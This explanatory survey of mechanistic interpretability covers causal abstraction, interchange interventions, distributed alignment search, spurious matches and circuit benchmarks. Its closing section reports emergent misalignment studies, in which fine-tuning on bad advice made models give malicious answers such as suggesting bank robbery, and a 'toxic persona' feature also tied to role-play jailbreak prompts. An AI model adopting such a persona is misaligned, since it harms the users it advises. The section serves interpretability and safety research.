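A single pair can mislead because, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying y + z would also give 12. Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If 180 of 200 swaps match, IIA is 90%. Even with single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample. They also have to compare IIA with chance, which is 50% for a task with two equally common answers.

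### Finding a variable that no single neuron holds

The hierarchical equality task shows how a variable can correspond to several neurons. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs (as with two stars and two moons) or differ in both. An obvious algorithm calculates whether the first pair match (B₁) and whether the second pair match (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

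Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for this task. Two of its neurons calculate ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when the first two items match, and one is positive when they differ, so B₁ corresponds to the two neurons together. Copying only one of them from a source run may have no effect. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 5 in the source, the neurons are 0 and 3, and copying the 0 into a run with matching items replaces a 0 with a 0.

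Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers studied a network trained on hierarchical equality and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. The researchers did find a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

To see why rotation helps, suppose two neurons in the adding network store s and z as a mixture:

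h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6z

h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8z

The network's output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + z. For the base, where s and z are both 3, the neurons are (0.6, 4.2). For the source, where s is 9 and z is 7, they are (3, 11). Copying h₁ alone gives an output of 6.48 and copying h₂ alone gives 15.52, so neither neuron holds s. The rotation

s = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

z = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

separates the two quantities. Setting s to 9, leaving z at 3 and rotating back gives (5.4, 7.8), and the network now outputs 12.

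Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the rotation. It makes swaps on many pairs of inputs and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures IIA on other pairs. The researcher also has to choose how many dimensions each variable takes up. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a version of DAS that learns this number too, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

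A perfect IIA doesn't establish what a variable contains. The original DAS experiments found perfect matches for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). But further analysis showed that the supposed representation of entailment could be broken down into the identities of the individual words. Swapping the identities of both words also swaps the relation between them, so a representation of the words passes the same test as a representation of the relation. The representation of equality did not break down this way.

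### What causal abstraction is meant to unify

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, claim that the theory gives many interpretability methods a common language. Their list covers:

- activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis
- circuit analysis and causal scrubbing
- sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search
- concept erasure, differential binary masking and steering.

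These methods all combine a change to some part of the network with a view about what that part represents. Rotations and sparse autoencoders both provide new variables for describing the activations. In the 2023 talk, Geiger said that more or less everything in mechanistic interpretability fits the framework, but doubted that probes, visualisations and some kinds of feature attribution identify mechanisms.

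These methods share a common language, but their evidence differs in strength. Patching a head without a proposed algorithm shows that the head matters, whereas a high IIA also confirms many specific predictions. How strongly those predictions support the algorithm depends on how freely the researcher could pair it with the network.

### Why any algorithm can match any network

An alignment map redescribes a layer's activations in new coordinates and can be undone exactly. A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits curved and arbitrarily complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

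- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
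- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the map can give each input its own identifying number in every coordinate. The value of whichever coordinate stands for s therefore identifies the input, from which s can be calculated. After the swap in the adding example, one coordinate identifies the source, (4, 5, 7), and the others identify the base, (1, 2, 3). No single input produces this mixture, so the map can pair it with any activations that are still unused. The proof picks ones that make the network output 12, which exist by the third assumption. The match is perfect even if the network never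 calculates x + y, because the map already contains the answers.

This theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. To test whether it can, the team trained small invertible neural networks as maps and compared them with linear maps, which in these experiments were rotations, possibly combined with a reflection.

On the hierarchical equality task, whether B₁ and B₂ seemed harder to find in the network's third layer depended on the choice of map. Linear maps gave a lower IIA there than in earlier layers, while nonlinear maps gave an almost perfect IIA in all three. With the most complex maps, IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

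The exception was an algorithm that keeps a copy of x₁ until the last step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. This seems to reflect the maps' limited capacity rather than a failure of the theorem, since a nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples, instead of 1.28 million, fitted those 1,000 with over 99% accuracy.

### A perfect score in an untrained language model

The team also tested the IOI task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the task has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. In the usual prompt, John gives Mary the drink, and the names appear in the order Mary, John, John. Adding the answer, Mary, makes the pattern ABBA, so the answer is the first name. If Mary gives John the drink instead, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is the second name. Copying the order variable from a run on an ABAB prompt into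 a run on an ABBA prompt should therefore change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

With nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, before any training. These models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the theorem's assumptions. However, when the team tried five further training runs of the largest model, they failed to find a match in one of them, possibly because they had not tuned the training of the map.

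The map needed for a good match became simpler as the model learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model began to learn the task. Maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

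Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition that a simple map finds what the network uses, while a complicated one does the task itself. Even their linear maps sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

Although unrestricted maps can find a variable that isn't there, researchers who allow only linear maps may miss one that is, since some networks store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols, storing a symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. The networks add these vectors together, so a single line can hold several occurrences of the same symbol, and a rotation can't separate their positions.

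### Tests on unseen inputs

In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names the map had seen in training. When the team trained and tested the map on different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Separating the names therefore distinguished the two models even without a limit on the map's complexity. But the researcher has to know which aspect of the inputs to hold back, and splitting the data by sentence alone had not been enough.

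Geiger and colleagues' reply to the theorem centres on generalisation. They compare the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if almost any correspondence between a physical system and a computation counts, then ordinary objects carry out countless computations. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help predict what happens on new inputs.

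Their example is a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the general algorithm, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with the arrows, the child's earlier representation of sameness covered only some kinds of item. They also cite research by Huang and colleagues on language models, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get variants of a task right. In one task, a model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might state the price in a different currency.

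They also describe a circuit that shows why a match can be unconvincing. Its unit D₂ calculates the final answer from all four items at once. Another unit, D₁, records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses it. One can still define the two variables of the usual algorithm:

- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the first pair match and the second pair don't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0, and the answer D₂ is 0. Changing B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 0 means setting D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. The answer changes to 1, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the edit overwrote the answer itself. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the strong intuition that this circuit does not really use the algorithm. They think the intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not what counts as implementation.

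*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions need not show where the detailed model represents each variable. Locating the variables requires assigning separate parts of the detailed model to each one. IIA normally assumes such a separation too, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* warns that real networks may not satisfy it. If two variables share a dimension, swapping one also disturbs the other.

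### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the search to linear maps makes false matches rarer but does not prevent them. In the later study *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for matches with an algorithm that no competent language model should use. The algorithm chooses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman".

Suppose a network has one direction for gender, g, and another for grammatical number, n. Let g be −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Both phrases are singular, so n is −1 for both. The network produces a plural verb only when n is above 0, and gender has no effect on the verb.

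DAS could still choose the diagonal direction halfway between g and n. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the states are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Copying the source's position along the diagonal adds 3 to both coordinates of the base, giving (0, 2), and the network produces a plural verb. In the opposite swap, (3, −1) becomes (0, −4), and the verb is singular. Swaps between inputs of the same gender change nothing. Every swap therefore matches the nonsensical algorithm, and IIA is 100%. The inputs differ along g, but the verb depends on n, and only the intervention connects the two.

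Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs are far enough apart relative to the size of the push required. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In Pythia-1b, swapping gender using a rotation alone had some effect on the verb. The effect was much stronger when the rotation was followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions.

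The second case is an algorithm that researchers had actually proposed, in which a model adding two-digit numbers tracks whether to carry a 1. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 91 for 27 + 64, which requires a carry. The sum 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying its carry variable into the first sum should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible maps found one.

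Further checks suggest that the match was spurious. Removing the two dimensions that the map found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The team could use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. They caution that later components may compensate for the removal, and that the model may still have a carry variable in a nonlinear form.

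As another check, the team moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For a real feature (the grammatical number of a sentence's subject), the activations from ordinary singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, the activations from ordinary inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. This check can expose a false match even when IIA is high, because it compares the intervention with where the network's activations normally lie.

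### Matches that hold only for some inputs

A match can also mislead when the test inputs cover too few cases. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and copies X₁ to an intermediate unit and from there to its output. If X₁ and X₂ are equal in every test, an algorithm that copies X₂ instead will pass them all. Both give 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), and setting the intermediate value to 0 or 1 has the same effect in both. But on (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

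If we added the condition that the two inputs must be equal, the algorithm's predictions would be correct wherever it applied, but it would still have the wrong input as the cause. The pruned circuits for pronouns had much the same fault, since some relied on the two names always having opposite genders.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) sets out the choices more formally. An abstraction can be required to hold in one environment (a particular distribution of inputs and background conditions), in every possible environment, or in a chosen range of them. Requiring it to hold in every environment would rule out many useful explanations of typical behaviour. A chosen range is a compromise that also makes clear where someone can rely on the explanation.

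Sometimes no single algorithm fits all the inputs of interest. A network might add x and y first on some inputs and y and z first on others, so each algorithm would have a mediocre IIA overall. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) learn a combination that assigns different simple algorithms to different inputs. On two toy tasks, the combination described a fine-tuned GPT-2 small more accurately than a single algorithm did.

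Such a combination can also leave some inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues found that explaining more inputs usually lowers the IIA, so a researcher can set the accuracy they need and look for the combination that covers the most inputs. An IIA of 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs the combination covers.

The algorithm that matches a network most exactly is not always the most useful explanation. Suppose a network does hierarchical equality correctly except for one pair of items that it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may explain more because it lets us attribute the network's wrong answers to its misrepresenting that pair.

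### Comparing networks without stating an algorithm

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right algorithm, and several different algorithms can fit even a tiny network. Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an algorithm, so they don't need to state what it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The procedure first finds the circuit that each of the two networks uses for the task. It then makes variants of each network by altering parts outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Finally, it tests whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be the closer match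 only about half the time.

Each of n rounds makes two such comparisons, one starting from each network. If s counts how often the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is close to 1 when the comparisons come out at chance (s is about n) and 0 when a network's own variant always wins (s is 2n).

To check the procedure, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high for transformers with the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

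On the IOI task, earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of various sizes. The new scores mostly matched this division, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, so an explanation of the smaller model might also apply to the larger one, which is about 17 times its size.

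The method still needs a reliable circuit for each network, because altering a part that matters would change the algorithm the method is supposed to preserve. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so it may miss a shared algorithm if one network stores its variables in a nonlinear form.

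## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network that computes it can be small enough for researchers to list and test every circuit inside it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports such a search on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. A set of labels was valid if each gate followed correctly from the gates before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid sets of labels in total, an average of about 536 each.

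They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its variables. A network of this depth could implement XOR with 56 distinct formulas that use AND, OR and negation. They tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

### How two algorithms fit one network

An invented network shows how this can happen. It has four hidden units:

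- h₁ = a + b
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, and the network answers 1 if this is above 0.5.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

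The units h₁ and h₂ implement "at least one input is 1, but not both". The units h₃ and h₄ implement "only a is 1, or only b is 1". Either pair alone gives the correct answer for all four inputs, so both are perfect circuits.

Here an interchange intervention shows that neither algorithm fully explains the network. Suppose we copy h₁ and h₂ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The "at least one, but not both" algorithm predicts that the output changes to 0. But h₄ is still 1, so the network still outputs 1. In the trained XOR network, however, both algorithms the team tried passed every such test.

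One circuit can also have several valid sets of labels. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two binary inputs, a and b, using two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1), and the output 3h₁ − 2h₂. On the four possible inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, while h₂ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 3. Either unit can be labelled an OR gate by using a low cut-off or an AND gate by using a high one. The labels are valid as long as one unit is OR and the other is AND, so we can't tell from the four ordinary runs which unit is which.

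The team repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

A task with four possible inputs gives an explanation very few chances to fail, so these counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

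### Many circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers made five sets of prompts for this same task, four with words from different frequency bands and one with a mixture. For each model and set, they ran the ACDC search on three independent samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

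They measured how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average index of 0.37, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share only about 54. In every model, the index was 0.01 to 0.03 higher for circuits from the same band. Larger models had a larger share of connections that appeared in only one band's circuit. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

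To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. The ratio is the transfer efficiency:

average gain on the other bands / gain on the band's own prompts.

The efficiency would be close to 0 if the added connections did something specific to their band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by about 1 point. Across the five models, the efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

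The small advantage on a band's own prompts was statistically reliable only when the researchers replaced removed activations with values from other prompts. The advantage was not clear when they used zeros or averages, but those replacements also damaged the circuits much more. The results of interchange interventions, which copy activations from one prompt to another, were consistent with the transfer results. In the four larger models, copying the activations at the last word made the model give the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band.

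A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when there is one. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with a cue at the start of the prompt selecting the rule. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average efficiency of −6%.

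The copying circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, since the circuits from rarer words kept more connections. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared mechanism than for the claim that any pruned circuit can replace another. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found high transfer, between 94% and 99%.

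Having several circuits is harmless if they all lead to the same conclusions about what the researcher wants to predict or change. Someone who wants to know how Pythia copies words can keep the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, because those connections preserve nearly all the accuracy in the four larger models. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so someone who wanted to disable copying could remove any of them. In the invented XOR network, by contrast, removing h₃ and h₄ changes no answers, and a researcher who knew only that circuit would wrongly expect its removal to disable the behaviour.

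### Accept them all, or narrow them down?

One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, when critics showed that the interventions of distributed alignment search (DAS) could work through normally dormant pathways, the method's defenders replied that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

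This standard works well for the copying circuits. Whether it works for the XOR network depends on what one wants to control, because two circuits can predict the same answers but different effects of an edit. Joshi and colleagues add that an explanation's success on a set of test inputs is weak evidence of how it will do on new inputs, unless the evidence rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the tests. For example, the pruned pronoun circuits failed on names of the same gender.

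The other response is to add criteria. The simplest criterion is to prefer smaller explanations, but this did not leave only one explanation of the XOR network. In the four-unit network, both circuits have two units, so we can't choose between them by size. Even when one explanation is slightly larger, it is hard to see why a single extra neuron should rule out a completely different algorithm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the available choices more generally. An explanation e answers questions about a network, such as what the output will be after a certain edit. Its error is

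L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For interchange interventions, D is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't, so interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

If several explanations have an error of 0, asking more questions can eliminate some of them but never add any. This is the main remedy when a network has several mechanisms that each produce the behaviour, like the two pairs of units in the XOR example. The two modular-addition algorithms also give the same answers, and researchers told them apart by asking how the logits depend on a − b.

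Asking more questions does not help much if an explanation can take any form. With unrestricted maps, an algorithm can match even a random network perfectly. Researchers therefore also have to limit which explanations they consider, and report that limit as an assumption rather than a finding. If several explanations remain after both steps, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

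### Testing the methods on a known circuit

When researchers don't know how a network works, they can't tell whether a method has found the right circuit. One solution is to study networks built to use a known mechanism. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow specified circuits, and this training makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

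In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained an InterpBench-style model to perform the IOI task with a known circuit. Most of the benchmark instead uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

For ordinary models, the benchmark measures how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers:

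f = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated),

where each term is a logit difference. It calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, so that a method can't benefit from a lucky choice of size. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 over the range of sizes, and 0 is best. A second score, the circuit performance ratio, is the average of f itself. If f were 1.1 at every size, the distance would be 0.1 and the performance ratio 1.1. The performance ratio therefore rewards circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

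For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance, IOI in GPT-2 small | Distance, IOI in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
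| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over inputs did best overall, and methods that score connections did better than those that score whole components. Exact patching had the best result on GPT-2 small but ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor ranking may be because they ran this slow method on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately and can miss how several act together. The planted test covers only one model, so its ranking is tentative. But in GPT-2 small, the connections chosen by four methods matched the full model almost equally well, and a close match does not show that a method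 has found the right connections.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks either. On the Pythia copying task, circuits found by ACDC, which is not in the table, recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the four larger models. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%.

A separate part of the benchmark tests how well methods find an algorithm's variables. DAS did best overall. On simple multiple-choice questions, one variable was the position of the right answer in the list. For this variable in Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 79% accuracy across layers, compared with 56% for a selection of individual channels and 48% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. DAS's lead over the autoencoders is unsurprising, because its training used the algorithm and theirs did not. Their failure to beat the original channels is more informative. In two-digit addition, every method was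 close to chance in Gemma at finding a variable for carrying the 1, and the results for Llama were only slightly better.

Later entries improved on some of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on ten submitted methods. One combined the scores of four circuit-finding methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best version of EAP-IG. It was better at finding parts that push towards the right answer, but its circuit favours that answer far more than the model does. Another submission recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Its circuits matched the full models very closely on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared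 with 0.13 for one of the EAP-IG baselines.

The team that worked on variables made large gains, partly by using nonlinear maps. These gains are harder to interpret because flexible maps can produce a match by themselves, but the benchmark's hidden IOI test uses new names, which guards against some false matches.

### Random networks and repeated samples

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise will produce about 50 false positives.

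*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success. That success comes from the words of the reviews, much as autoencoders found readable features in random transformers. A better control is to test whether the trained network scores clearly higher than randomised copies. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

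Besides using random copies as controls, researchers can randomise a single block of the network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation. The nonsense pronoun task was a similar control for pruning.

A finding should also hold on a new sample of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on many separate prompts. The standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effects were approximated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies.

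The team then searched for a circuit on each of 100 bootstrap resamples, which draw examples at random from the original dataset, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, of only 0.56. The choice of settings could matter even more. On a year-completion task, two versions of the method found circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that did about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but their overlap was only 0.09.

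Some of this instability has causes other than rival explanations. In the same Llama model, the circuits for IOI and subject-verb agreement disagreed with the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts, so they were poor explanations. They were also very small, so a few borderline connections could change the overlap a great deal. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results do not prove that several explanations would remain with unlimited data.

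One tentative suggestion is to call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections would share about 89. The Pythia copying circuits fall short, since even those from the same band averaged between 0.39 and 0.79. Yet they performed equally well on one another's test prompts. Low overlap is therefore a reason to distrust the exact list of connections and to repeat the search, keeping only the connections that recur, but it does not show that the general account of the mechanism is wrong.

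### What each kind of evidence supports

Many disagreements about uniqueness arise because a paper claims more than its experiment could show. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
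| Association: activations at a layer predict refusal | People can read refusal off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

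A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a network by running the same prompt again with one change. The result depends on what else stays fixed, because later attention heads can compensate for a missing one. Anyone who claims that a head was necessary has to specify whether later heads could compensate during the test.

Some common phrases imply more than the tests show. Patching can show that a set of parts is enough to change the behaviour, but calling that set "the circuit" also implies that no other set would do. Similarly, people can use a steering direction to make a model more polite, but that direction may combine several concepts.

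Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They based this judgement partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than the number of wrong findings.

How far a researcher needs to narrow down the possible explanations depends on the purpose. For classifying inputs as harmful or harmless, any description that keeps the two groups separable is enough, even if it mixes the underlying features. Steering a model requires finding the group of directions that belongs to a concept, but not identifying each direction within it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual features from one another, because otherwise the edit may change other knowledge stored in the model.

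## What can these explanations say about the behaviour of large language models?

No one has explained a commercial language model as fully as researchers have explained networks trained to do modular addition. Since 2025, though, OpenAI and Anthropic have partly traced several behaviours of their own models to internal features. Their experiments mostly test what makes a feature fire and how changing the feature affects the behaviour. Explanations of the computation in between are often still hypotheses.

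### Bad advice and misaligned personas

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in any of eight subjects. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

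To find out what the training had changed, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by

average activation after − average activation before.

They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features in this ranking and kept the ten that gave the most control over misalignment. Adding any one of these ten to the original model made its answers more misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. Strong steering can make any model incoherent, so the team limited the steering strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or below.

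The strongest feature fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts written to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. The team named this feature the toxic persona. Most of the others relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

These features suggest an intermediate account, in which a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate any character who would give such advice, including that character's other habits. In a simplified example, the model gives a weight of 1% to a malicious character who offers bad car advice half the time, and 99% to a helpful one who does so 1% of the time. Each bad answer multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 50. The odds go from 1:99 to 50:99 after one answer and 2,500:99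 after two, which is a probability of 96%.

This calculation leaves out a third character, who is helpful in general but ignorant about cars. That character would fit the training examples just as well, so the account also has to explain why fine-tuning doesn't produce it. One clue comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers on a narrow subject made it broadly misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

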